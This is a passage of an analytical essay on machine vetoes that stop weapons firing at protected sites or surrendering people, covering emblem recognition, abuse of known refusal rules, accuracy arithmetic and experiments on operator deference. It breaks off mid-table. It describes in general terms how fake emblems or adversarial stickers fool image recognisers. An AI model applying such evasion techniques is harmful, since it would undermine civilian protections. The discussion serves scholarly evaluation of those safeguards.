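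Hinck and colleagues, whose work the German defence ministry funded, propose a "cross-frequency" emblem that would combine markings visible in several parts of the spectrum with active signals, such as a radar exchange between the protected site and the weapon. Encryption and authentication would make the signals harder to counterfeit. Additional Protocol I already allows medical units to identify themselves by light, radio and electronic means, so the proposal extends existing law.

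Receiving an active signal from a protected site is usually easier than recognizing the site itself. At Kunduz, the hospital's coordinates were on a list in Bagram, but the gunship's data link had failed. A transmitter on the roof could have reached the aircraft directly if the aircraft had carried a receiver. The hospital would also have had to keep the transmitter working and powered, and to trust every armed force nearby enough to broadcast its position.

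A related proposal would send the emblem over the internet. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, describe Whiteflag, an open standard for digital versions of protective signs. An aid organisation could use it to mark a hospital, convoy or safety zone, and could encrypt the message so that only parties it trusts can read it. The message goes onto a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter unnoticed, so an armed force would find it hard to deny later that the information had been available.

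Whiteflag has reached level 5 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness. This means the software works and testers found it useful, but nobody has yet worked out how to integrate it safely into military systems. Devitt and colleagues also describe a similar system that USAID, the American aid agency, was developing to send the locations of civilian sites directly to military data links. The United States has since closed USAID.

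These schemes would mostly help organisations with staff, equipment and a reason to register. Neither the family in the Uruzgan convoy nor Zemari Ahmadi's Corolla had a transmitter.

### What the Australian trials measured

Australia has gone further than most countries in testing symbol recognition but has published very little about the results. Lewis and Ilachinski mention in a footnote that Australian forces have conducted field experiments "showing the utility of this function", but they don't describe the design or give any numbers.

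In one of the pictures Devitt and colleagues provide, a standard open-source detector, Faster R-CNN, finds red crosses on the tents and lorries of a mobile military hospital. It draws one box around a tent and another around the cross. Because the cross's box lies inside the tent's, a simple rule can infer that the cross is on the tent.

Two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, ran related trials on recognising surrender for a government-funded research centre. In the published frames, which are highly magnified, the software has labelled a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. The frames show that detection is possible but not how often it fails, because examples selected for a paper are naturally ones that worked. Devitt and colleagues report no error rates for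 the symbols or the gestures.

Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, told the local news site Region (2023) that the vision software her research group used could detect red crosses and red crescents as well as weapons and vehicles.

Her group has since published an experiment on whether software labels affect people's decisions to fire. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films of people carrying objects such as rifles, phones and cameras. Some films had labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial Australian product. The labels made no detectable difference to whether the cadets fired. The experiment tested how people use labels when they can see the object for themselves, and didn't measure how well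 software finds a red cross. In a fuller account of the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) write that there is no evidence yet that such software reduces error or improves ethical decisions.

The proposals also come from a small group of people. Scholz co-wrote the MinAI proposal and the paper with the pictures, and Lewis co-wrote the paper with the pictures and CNA's report. Agreement among the three documents is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem.

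### The argument for a machine that can only refuse

With so little testing to go on, the case for automatic refusal rests mainly on an argument. Galliott and Scholz, and later Devitt and colleagues, put it in somewhat different ways, but it depends on three premises:

1. A machine that can only refuse adds no new attacks.
2. Wrongly holding fire usually costs less than wrongly firing.
3. Some protected classes are simple enough for a machine to recognise.

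If all three are true, a force loses little by installing the check, and even a mediocre check could save lives.

Devitt and colleagues support the claim about new attacks with a table of eight cases. The cases vary by whether the target is protected, whether the operator believes it is, and whether the machine detects protection. The weapon strikes only if neither the operator nor the machine finds the target protected. When the target is protected, only one of the four possible combinations ends in a mistaken strike, compared with two without the machine. They call the machine a safety net because it leaves in place everything a careful operator would do anyway.

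The table is logically correct, but its four combinations aren't equally likely. The operator and the machine can make the same error, for example when both rely on a dim infrared picture, and this limits how many of the operator's mistakes the machine can correct.

The table also treats the operator's judgement as fixed. Suppose an officer approves a doubtful target because they expect the weapon to turn away if there is a problem. The machine has then contributed to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, even though it never chose a target. Galliott and Scholz warn of a similar danger with more complicated systems, whose operators may lose the skill of making moral decisions, but they don't apply it to MinAI. They could plausibly reply that a machine which never certifies a target gives operators less to rely on, though that depends on how operators behave.

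Aborting a strike raises another difficulty because the weapon still has to come down somewhere. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a munition in flight towards a building that a child has just entered. It seems right to her that the munition should be able to abort or change course. She then imagines a weapon that compares the harm of hitting different corners of the building and picks one. That weapon might well save lives, but it is choosing where to strike, so the argument for letting weapons refuse to strike no longer applies to it.

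A force that holds fire can often find the target again, but it can't undo a death. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a real case in which a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road that military convoys used and thought they might be planting a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to another vantage point and saw that the diggers were children. If the diggers had been planting a bomb, the crew would have lost very little by moving.

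Refusing a lawful strike can also lead to civilian deaths, for example if it stops a crew from hitting a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town. Devitt and colleagues leave out such deaths, describing the harm of a false refusal only as a military objective not achieved. The officers in Kabul believed that a car bomb was on its way to a crowded airport. If they had been right, a refusal could have led to far more deaths than the strike.

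Exempting urgent strikes from automatic refusal would switch off the check in the situations where hospitals have most needed it. Devitt and colleagues report that most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen came from dynamic targeting, meaning strikes at short notice, and they put Kunduz in the same category. CNA's advice on tactical patience already makes an exception for self-defence and for important targets that are about to escape. A short automatic pause, or a veto that a second officer could lift, seems a better compromise. The claim that refusals do little military harm is much stronger for planned strikes on fixed buildings, because a day's delay rarely matters.

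### Abuse of a known refusal rule

Software can probably learto recognize a clean red cross in daylight, but an enemy can paint one on an ammunition store. A pilot may disbelieve the emblem, but a weapon hard-coded to spare anything marked with it has to abort the strike. Fighters who know the rule could use the emblem to protect themselves more reliably than it now protects hospitals.

Galliott and Scholz answer that such deception is perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, though that article covers only deception used to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Using an emblem merely as a shield falls more naturally under Article 38, which bans improper use. It is illegal either way, but they accept that many fighters ignore the law. They add that a red cross is conspicuous, so surveillance aircraft could look for new ones and planners could ask the Red Cross whether a site is genuine.

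Devitt and colleagues suggest that software should check the emblem against other evidence and detect conflicts, such as a red cross on a vehicle with the outline of a tank. It could also check whether an official beacon is present and whether satellite images show military equipment nearby. This should work for tanks, but it would be less useful against a launcher hidden in an ordinary lorry or a command post in an ordinary house, because their shapes don't conflict with the emblem.

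The best answer to false emblems is probably MinAI's restriction to unexpected objects. Once intelligence staff establish that an emblem is false, they can record it as expected, and the weapon will no longer react to it. But that takes time, and a mobile launcher crew displaying a false emblem may need protection for only an hour.

The same restriction deals with real hospitals that have lost their protection. A hospital can lose it if fighters use the building to harm the enemy, but an attacker must normally give a warning first and allow reasonable time to comply. A camera can't establish whether anyone gave that warning. MinAI leaves the question to the people who approve the target, and CNA's alert leaves it to whoever receives it. Lewis and Ilachinski say that a visible symbol doesn't prove a site is still protected.

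Because this judgment is left to people, the weapon will attack if officers wrongly conclude that a hospital has become a headquarters and record its emblem as expected. MinAI could catch only errors in which nobody realises that the target is a hospital, as happened at Kunduz. Devitt and colleagues say the hospital there displayed a red crescent, but American investigators found no emblem readily visible at night.

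Enemies can also attack the recogniser. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling ordinary wear on stop signs, and a classifier labelled every one as a 45 mph speed limit. Someone could alter a red cross in the same way, so that people would still recognise it but a weapon would not. A second team tried the altered signs on a detector, which identified them correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz attribute the first result to flaws in the experiment, such as cropping each sign perfectly by hand before classification. But in the same year, members of the first team made stickers that hid stop signs from detectors too.

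Galliott and Scholz want developers to publish the code and training images for MinAI. Other researchers could then find its weaknesses, poorer countries could afford it, and arms companies would have less excuse for leaving it out. But an enemy could also test decoys privately against the published software until one worked. Galliott and Scholz are probably still right to favour publication, since a secret recogniser would also have weaknesses and fewer people would be looking for them.

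### Whether surrender is simple enough

Galliott and Scholz put surrender on the same list as painted emblems, although they acknowledge that the items vary in difficulty. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that surrender is a different kind of problem. He accepts that a crude rule might identify an enemy soldier, such as a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, a machine must also work out what the soldier is doing, including whether he has dropped the weapon, left cover and raised his hands. Because the signals of surrender depend on the circumstances, the machine must also interpret what he intends, which Sparrow considers harder still.

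In 2015, Sparrow wrote that even the most sophisticated vision systems could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving platform in natural light. These systems have improved greatly since, so that part of the argument is dated. Devitt and colleagues also suggest that software could detect the act of surrender itself by looking for a change from a person holding a gun to a person with raised hands and the gun on the ground. But this covers only the most standard form of surrender, and Sparrow's point about context still applies to other forms.

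A refusal function could leave that context to a person and halt an attack whenever it detects raised hands. The harder problem is enforcing the surrender. Under Additional Protocol I, someone who has surrendered must not commit a hostile act or try to escape. An infantryman can ensure this by taking the person prisoner, but a drone usually can't. A fighter could raise his hands whenever a drone appeared and pick up his rifle when it left. This would be much easier than painting a red cross, and commanders would probably demand an override after it had happened two or three times.

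Sparrow doubts that any of four possible remedies would entirely succeed: surrender beacons, requiring a human's permission to attack, restricting the targets or munitions, and confining autonomous weapons to particular domains. Devitt and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that beacons or text messages might have saved Iraqi soldiers who wanted to surrender in the 1991 Gulf War, though they accept that new laws might be necessary to prevent exploitation. But a soldier would need to have the beacon before he decided to surrender, and his commanders would have good reason to confiscate it.

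The value of recognising surrender also depends on the weapon. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash" by how much opportunity they have to operate independently between release and impact. Hardly anyone has time to surrender to a missile that arrives ten seconds after launch, but people do have time to surrender to a munition that circles for an hour, so it would be the most sensible weapon on which to try surrender recognition first.

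### Which alerts would have fired in Kabul

Lewis and Ilachinski end their report by asking whether AI could have helped in the Kabul strike of August 2021. They name three measures that might have: an alert about transient civilians, an automated pause, and a better picture of civilian patterns of life. They don't say when each would have taken effect, but public facts about the strike allow a rough estimate for these measures and for the other three alerts.

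| Function | Evidence it needed | When it could have fired |
|---|---|---|
| Transient-civilian alert | The child on the drone video | About two minutes before launch |
| Change alert | An earlier image of the courtyard | At about the same time, if planners had such an image |
| Swapped-vehicle alert | A different car from the one the drones had been following | Never, as far as is known, because they followed the same Corolla all day |
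| Protected-symbol alert | An emblem on the car or house | Never, because neither is known to have had one |
| Civilian pattern of life | A record of the aid group's premises | Hours before launch, when the car stopped there |

The transient-civilian alert is the simplest design. As CNA describes it, the software looks for additional people around the target, so it wouldn't have needed to recognise a child. But if the alert reported only one more person in the courtyard, officers who already believed the driver was a bomber could have taken that person for an accomplice. To change their minds, the alert would probably have had to show them where to look in the picture and leave them time to do so.

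The automated pause could have provided that time and might have saved the seven children. Ahmadi would still have been in danger, because neither the alert nor the pause gave any reason to doubt that he was a bomber.

The swapped-vehicle alert would not have caught that error, in which analysts connected reports about a white Corolla with the wrong white Corolla. The alert compares a vehicle with earlier images of the vehicle the drones were following, so it can't detect that they were following the wrong one from the start.

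Only the civilian pattern of life could have corrected the misidentification, and none of the four alerts covers it. Lewis and Ilachinski note that targeting staff count visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against a person but have no process for counting visits to harmless places in the person's favour. Ahmadi reportedly stopped at his employer's premises during the day, and the employer was registered with USAID, so part of the American government already knew about the organisation. An alert about that stop would have given the analysts an innocent explanation to test while they still had time, though the stop alone would not have cleared him, since a bomber can have a job or be inspecting a target.

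Lewis and Ilachinski call the exercise "a validating step" for their findings, but it is a weak validation because they chose the measures after they knew what had gone wrong. They also don't consider how often the same functions would have given false alarms. A car that drives around Kabul for eight hours passes hundreds of people, and an alert for each of them would soon have become useless. To be useful, the software would have had to watch only the area around a planned point of impact, shortly before launch. Nobody appears to have published a fairer test, which would run all four alerts on recorded video from many strikes, including those that hit the right target, and count both the useful warnings and the false ones.

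## How much harm a veto of given accuracy would prevent

Without such a test, anyone estimating the benefit of a veto has to assume some numbers. Suppose an armed force plans 1,000 strikes and 50 of them are mistaken, a base rate of 5%. The other 950 are lawful strikes on correctly identified targets. The force installs a veto with a catch rate of 80% and a false refusal rate of 10%, and at first everyone obeys it. These figures and the variations on them are all assumptions.

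### Why most refusals would be wrong

The machine stops 40 of the 50 mistaken strikes and 95 of the 950 lawful ones, so about 30% of its 135 refusals are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 planned strikes had been mistaken, the same machine would stop 8 of them and 99 lawful ones, and 7.5% of its refusals would be correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false refusal rate, the share of refusals that are right is

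bc / [bc + (1 − b)f]

The invented totals used earlier to illustrate the uncertainty in the base rate gave a range of 0.08% to 3%. About one refusal in five would be right at 3%, compared with about one in 157 at 0.08%.

Other warning systems have this problem too. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, gives the example of a cargo scanner that catches 90% of bombs and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless items. If about 1% of items contain a bomb, only 15% of the alarms are right, so the operator finds the alarms usually wrong even though the developer considers the detector excellent. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* reaches the same conclusion about collision warnings in cars, since collisions are also rare.

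When a force improves its intelligence, its veto looks worse. Cutting mistaken strikes from 50 to 10 lowers the share of refusals that are right from 30% to 7.5%. *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings* describes this effect and demonstrates it in an experiment. The remaining mistakes are probably also harder to spot, so the catch rate might fall too.

A refusal that is usually wrong can still be useful if little is lost by checking it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) suggests that a 5% chance of breast cancer may be enough to justify further examination. By that standard, a 7.5% chance that a strike is mistaken would justify another look at a fixed building that will still be there tomorrow, though it is a weaker reason to abandon the strike.

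The false refusal rate also has to be measured per strike, because the rate per frame makes a veto look more accurate than it is. A veto that runs on live video might process 100 frames before impact. If each frame carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false refusal, and the errors are independent, the chance of refusing a lawful strike is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, almost 100 times the rate per frame.

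Even a very rare failure of identification can be deadly when a system makes enough checks, as Patriot air-defence batteries did in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in a month when the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. About 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Patriots fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members.

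### When the machine relies on the same records

Now suppose that half of the 50 mistaken strikes result from errors in records that the machine also relies on and cannot check, such as the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike. The machine lets all 25 of those through. It catches 80% of the other 25, which is 20 strikes, or 40% of the total. It still refuses 95 lawful strikes, so only 17% of its refusals are correct. Even perfect recognition would stop only five more mistaken strikes, because the machine would still miss the 25 caused by faulty records.

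The force might not notice. Swets and colleagues warn that a system's measured accuracy will be too high if its own output helps establish the right answers. A similar problem arises if a force scores its veto against its own target files, which contain the same errors. In the example, the force would know of 25 mistaken strikes, see that the machine had caught 20, and report a catch rate of 80%.

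Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, says that a person can catch a machine's errors either by re-examining the data the machine used or by checking something it has not considered. The same distinction applies when a machine checks people's work, and only new evidence can expose a faulty record. The transient-civilian alert that Lewis and Ilachinski propose would provide new evidence because it uses live images.

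### Overrides and extra strikes

The results for the earlier case without shared error change if operators can override the machine. If they honour 30% of its refusals without being able to tell good ones from bad, they avert 12 mistaken strikes instead of 40 and give up 28 or 29 lawful strikes instead of 95. The 30% is an assumption, and the true share could be close to zero if operators start ignoring the refusals. Cazares recounts that in 1987 someone on an American warship off Bahrain had turned off a radar system's audible alarm because its frequent beeps were annoying. The operator was looking away when the system flashed a warning of an Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

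Averting 12 mistaken strikes leaves 38 per 1,000 planned, which is an improvement if the force plans as many strikes as before. But it might plan more, because software supplies targets faster or because commanders feel safer with a veto installed. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, warns that software support for targeting decisions, used at speed and scale, could increase civilian harm. If the force planned about 32% more strikes, or about 1,316 (1,000 × 50/38), the number of mistaken strikes would return to 50 and the benefit would be lost.

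If the veto prevents a share e of mistaken strikes, the break-even increase is e/(1 − e). The table shows this increase for four versions of the example.

| Assumptions | Mistaken strikes averted per 1,000 | Mistaken strikes remaining | Increase in planned strikes that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error, all refusals honoured | 40 | 10 | 400% |
| Half of mistakes shared, all refusals honoured | 20 | 30 | 67% |
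| No shared error, 30% of refusals honoured | 12 | 38 | 32% |
| Half of mistakes shared, 30% of refusals honoured | 6 | 44 | 14% |

The base rate doesn't affect this calculation as long as it stays the same, so an outsider who doesn't know how often a force makes mistakes can still compare a rise in its strikes with the break-even. The outsider would have to allow for refusals, though, because the veto stops some planned strikes. A 32% increase in planned strikes appears as an increase of only about 26% in strikes carried out.

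The comparison counts against the veto only if the veto caused the increase. If the force would have planned 1,316 strikes anyway, about 66 would have been mistaken without the veto, so the veto would have prevented 16 mistaken strikes.

The break-even comes sooner if the extra strikes are more likely to be mistaken than the old ones. Analysts who have used up their best-documented targets may move on to doubtful ones. If 10% of the extra strikes are mistaken, the benefit disappears once strikes increase by only 16%. It also disappears with no extra strikes if officers check targets less carefully and the base rate rises from 5% to about 6.6%. A force that doesn't investigate its strikes on the ground would probably miss such a small change.

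### A formula for net harm

Counting mistaken strikes leaves out bystanders, the consequences of sparing a real target, and attacks with other weapons. The change in civilian deaths after a force installs a veto is

Δ = N′[b′(1 − e)M + (1 − b′)(C + gL) + qrW] − N[bM + (1 − b)C]

A negative Δ means fewer deaths. The terms are:

- N and N′ are the numbers of planned strikes before and after the change, and b and b′ are the base rates.
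- M is the average number of civilians killed in a mistaken strike, and C the average number of bystanders killed in a lawful one.
- e is the share of mistaken strikes averted. It equals hc(1 − s), where h is the share of refusals that operators honour, c is the catch rate where the machine has independent information, and s is the share of mistakes that the machine shares.
- g is the share of lawful strikes prevented. It equals hf, where f is the false refusal rate.
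- L is the net number of civilian deaths from preventing a lawful strike: those the surviving target goes on to cause, minus the bystanders spared.
- q is the share of all planned strikes that the veto stops, or b′e + (1 − b′)g.
- r is the share of stopped strikes that the force replaces with another attack, and W is the number of civilian deaths each replacement adds, compared with leaving the target alone.

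L can be negative. For example, refusing to bomb an almost empty depot beside a block of flats may spare bystanders and lead to no civilian deaths later.

If the number and quality of strikes stay the same and the force uses no substitutes for refused strikes, the original veto saves lives on balance as long as 40M is greater than 95L. If a mistaken strike kills five civilians on average (M = 5), the veto breaks even when each refused lawful strike leads to an average of 2.1 civilian deaths (L = 2.1). With 10 mistaken strikes instead of 50, it breaks even at 0.4 deaths.

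If operators override right and wrong refusals equally often, this comparison doesn't change, because overrides reduce the benefit of right refusals and the harm from wrong ones in the same proportion. Operators improve the balance only if they are better than chance at telling which refusals are right.

Substitute weapons could cancel much of the benefit. A commander whose guided missile refuses to strike a building may still have artillery, which has no veto. In the original example, if L is zero, the veto saves 200 lives by preventing 40 mistaken strikes. If the force replaces half of the 135 refused strikes with shelling, this benefit disappears if each replacement kills about three civilians. There seem to be no published figures for how often forces make such substitutions or how many people die as a result, so r and W are guesses.

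Collateral deaths matter when the number of strikes rises, since the additional lawful strikes also kill bystanders. Take the case in which operators honour 30% of refusals. If one bystander dies for every ten lawful strikes, and L is zero, the increase that cancels the benefit falls from 32% to 21%. (More strikes might also shorten a war and save lives that way, which the formula does not count.)

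The formula counts only civilian deaths, but a commander would also have to consider soldiers killed by targets that the machine spared. In Wolf's reading of the law, a precaution is feasible, and therefore required, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. Wolf points out that a force cannot weigh the two properly until it has measured how often its system errs.

### Where to set the threshold

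A developer can change the balance between catch rate and false refusals without improving the software. The machine scores each planned strike by how likely it is to be mistaken, and refuses those that score above a threshold. Mistaken strikes tend to score higher, but their scores overlap with those of lawful strikes, so lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the rate of false refusals. In signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, the curve that plots these two rates against each other at every threshold is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Changing the threshold picks a different point on the curve, while moving the whole curve requires better evidence.

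The table shows several points on one such curve, again with 50 mistaken strikes in 1,000, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The second row is the original veto. The last column applies if operators honour refusals at random, at a rate equal to the share of refusals that are right.

| False refusal rate | Catch rate | Mistaken strikes refused | Lawful strikes refused | Share of refusals that are right | Mistaken strikes averted after overrides |
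|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 45 | 190 | 19% | 9 |
| 10% | 80% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 12 |
| 5% | 68% | 34 | 48 | 42% | 14 |
| 2% | 53% | 26 | 19 | 58% | 15 |
| 1% | 42% | 21 | 10 | 69% | 14 |

The most cautious machine would detect the most mistakes but prevent the fewest. Real operators won't follow this rule exactly, but research on alarms describes the same danger. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and that frequent false alarms can then reduce operators' trust. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare.

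If everyone obeys the machine, Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, the machine should refuse when the evidence is at least S times as likely for a mistaken strike as for a lawful one, where

S = [(1 − b)/b] × (cost of refusing a lawful strike / cost of allowing a mistaken one)

Suppose allowing one mistaken strike is as bad as refusing 20 lawful ones. With a base rate of 5%, S is 19/20, or 0.95, and the best setting on the same curve has a catch rate of 86% and a false refusal rate of 15%. With a base rate of 1%, S rises to about 5, and the best setting has a catch rate of 62% and a false refusal rate of 3.5%. A force that starts making fewer mistakes should therefore require stronger evidence before its veto refuses a strike.

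No single setting will suit every strike, because the consequences of errors also differ. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects a fixed threshold on legal grounds, as Sari does. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds when several responses of increasing strength are possible. A moderate score could trigger an alert, which would delay the strike by a few minutes, and only a high score would block the weapon.

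A force could also send every refusal to a second check. In Cazares's cargo scanner example, a more expensive machine examines only the 590 items that the first one flagged. Together the machines catch 88 of the 100 bombs instead of 90, but the share of final alarms that are right rises from 15% to 81%. In the original strike example, suppose a second reviewer upholds 90% of the correct refusals and overturns 90% of the wrong ones. The force then stops 36 mistaken strikes and only 9 or 10 lawful ones. To be that accurate, the reviewer would need different evidence and enough time to examine it.

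### Which inputs matter most

The number of mistaken strikes averted is Nbhc(1 − s), so a 10% improvement in the catch rate averts as many mistaken strikes as a 10% improvement in the share of refusals honoured. The inputs differ in how uncertain they are and how far a force could change them.

The base rate, or how often the force is wrong without a veto, has the largest effect on how many lives a veto would save, and it is very uncertain. Wolf points out that, for precautions in general, halving an error rate of two in ten helps far more than halving one of one in a hundred. Without knowing the base rate, nobody can say whether a veto would save hundreds of people or a handful.

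The proportion of mistakes averted probably depends more on shared error and overrides than on the catch rate that developers advertise. In the least favourable case, the machine shares half of the mistakes, operators honour 30% of refusals, and the veto averts 6 mistaken strikes. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% would avert only one more. Getting operators to honour 60% of refusals instead would avert 12 in total, but it would also double the number of lawful strikes lost.

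Correcting the records could prevent more harm than any of these. If the force fixed half of the record errors that its machine could not detect, it would prevent 12 or 13 mistaken strikes, about twice as many as the veto prevents in the same case, without refusing any lawful ones. Lawfare makes a similar argument about Minab, blaming the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets rather than the use of AI in it.

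## How people respond when a machine advises or objects

If operators can override a machine's veto, it prevents a strike only when they accept it. They can err by going along with the machine when it wrongly approves a target, or by dismissing it when it rightly objects. The first error is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers often attribute the second to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice even when it is good. But operators may also dismiss an objection because they are sure of what they saw, or because the last ten objections were wrong.

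Most public concern is about automation bias. Human Rights Watch (2026), for example, warns that it can weaken the judgement that keeps attacks lawful. Most experiments also test automation bias, so there is much less evidence about people dismissing a machine's objections, which matters more for a veto.

### Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets

The largest experiment on military personnel is probably *Black Box Warfare* (2026). In two tests, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than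 from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

This result could mean that people would heed a machine's veto or that they would ignore it. If the participants distrusted software in general, they would probably discount its objections too. But if they were reluctant to kill on a machine's advice, they might welcome its objection to a strike. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it tested only advice to strike.

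Participants were more willing to accept the software's advice when it included extra detail. This suggests that a refusal should come with its evidence, such as the video frame showing a child or the date of the map that shows a school. But it doesn't mean the detail made participants better at judging the advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds, an aid described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The cadet could then change their own answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of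 similar age who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as sex and familiarity with AI. The cadets switched almost twice as often when told the aid had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Military education may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% during practice compared with the civilians' 52%.

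Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 44% of the cadets' trials, but this figure almost certainly doesn't measure how often cadets dismissed objections. They count 229 rejections of correct advice in 516 trials. With 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there would be about 524 trials with advice in total, so the 516 must include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. Many of the 229 "rejections" were probably trials in which a cadet had the right answer, saw the AI give the same one and changed nothing.

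Their data allow a rough estimate of how often an objection succeeds. Cadets switched answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, counting human and AI advice together. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted about half of their first answers. So even if every switch followed a contradiction, cadets gave way at most about 28% of the time when contradicted.

The Australian officer cadets seem to have been even harder to influence, since seeing AI labels did not detectably change their decisions to shoot. In one set of clips used by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, a person came out of a cabin holding either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. For a person in military clothing, the researchers' statistical model puts the chance of a correct decision at 94% with the rifle and 32% with the camera. The cadets therefore shot most of the people holding cameras, even when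 the labels were correct, so their resistance to influence is less reassuring than it sounds.

Many of these cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. That was sensible, since half of the labels were wrong, but it meant later correct labels were unlikely to help. The cadets were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones.

The evidence that labels had no effect is weaker for poor visibility. Only 27 cadets saw the blurred footage, compared with 54 who saw clear footage, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that would matter in war. In the blurred rifle clips, the estimated share of correct decisions was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with no label, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

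### Deference when people can't check

Other experiments found much more deference. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people from a university in a laboratory and then 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot, in person or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

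When the robot disagreed, most people deferred to it. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72% before the robot's advice to 54% after it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65% to 41%. Participants knew that the robot could make mistakes, but they never learned whether an answer was right, so they couldn't find out that its advice was worthless.

The comparison below includes the nine-country survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The survey used the aircraft task and supplied the civilian sample for the West Point study. The first two figures are upper limits that assume nobody changed an answer the aid had agreed with.

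| Participants | Task | Share of contradictions after which people switched |
|---|---|---|
| 236 West Point cadets | Identify an aircraft from visible features | At most 28% |
| About 9,000 adults in nine countries | The same | At most 46% |
| 135 people in a university laboratory | Remember a symbol seen for 0.65 seconds | 58% |
| 423 people online | The same | 67% |

Military training presumably explains part of the difference, but the tasks also differed in how easily people could check the advice. The cadets could look at the wing again, while Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory to rely on and rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with confidence of about 66, and those who changed it had started at about 49.

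If confidence makes people less likely to follow bad advice, it probably also makes them less likely to heed a correct objection. This is a problem for a machine veto, which has to work on crews that are confident and wrong. The officers in Kabul had watched the Corolla for eight hours, and the crew over Kunduz could see a large building that matched the description they had been given.

Holbrook and colleagues also found that participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, with odds of switching about 1.6 times as high in both experiments. This result is more encouraging, because a veto pushes in the same direction. They attribute it to reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. But sparing an enemy had no consequences for the participants, whereas a gunner who believes that the people on his screen are about to attack his own side has a strong reason to resist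 a suggestion that they are civilians.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied what makes people more or less willing to switch answers. People with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those in the middle about 25%, and those with the most about 16%. Harder rounds raised switching by three or four percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than two. These effects are modest, and switching includes any change of answer, even from wrong to right. Still, they suggest that a short briefing on a veto's test results would have little effect by itself.

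### Searching for armed people with a detector

*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019) used a task closer to what a drone operator does. In the study, 120 people looked for anyone carrying a weapon in pictures of 20 people each, up to three of them armed. In some sessions, a neural detector drew red boxes around people it classed as armed and blue boxes around the rest, so a blue box worked as a mild objection to treating someone as a target.

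Deza and colleagues divided participants into a stronger group, who found more of the armed people than the detector did, and a weaker group, who found fewer. Both groups made fewer false alarms (labelling unarmed people as armed) when the detector was on. The table shows sensitivity, or d′, which measures how well someone separates armed from unarmed people, counting both misses and false alarms.

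| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
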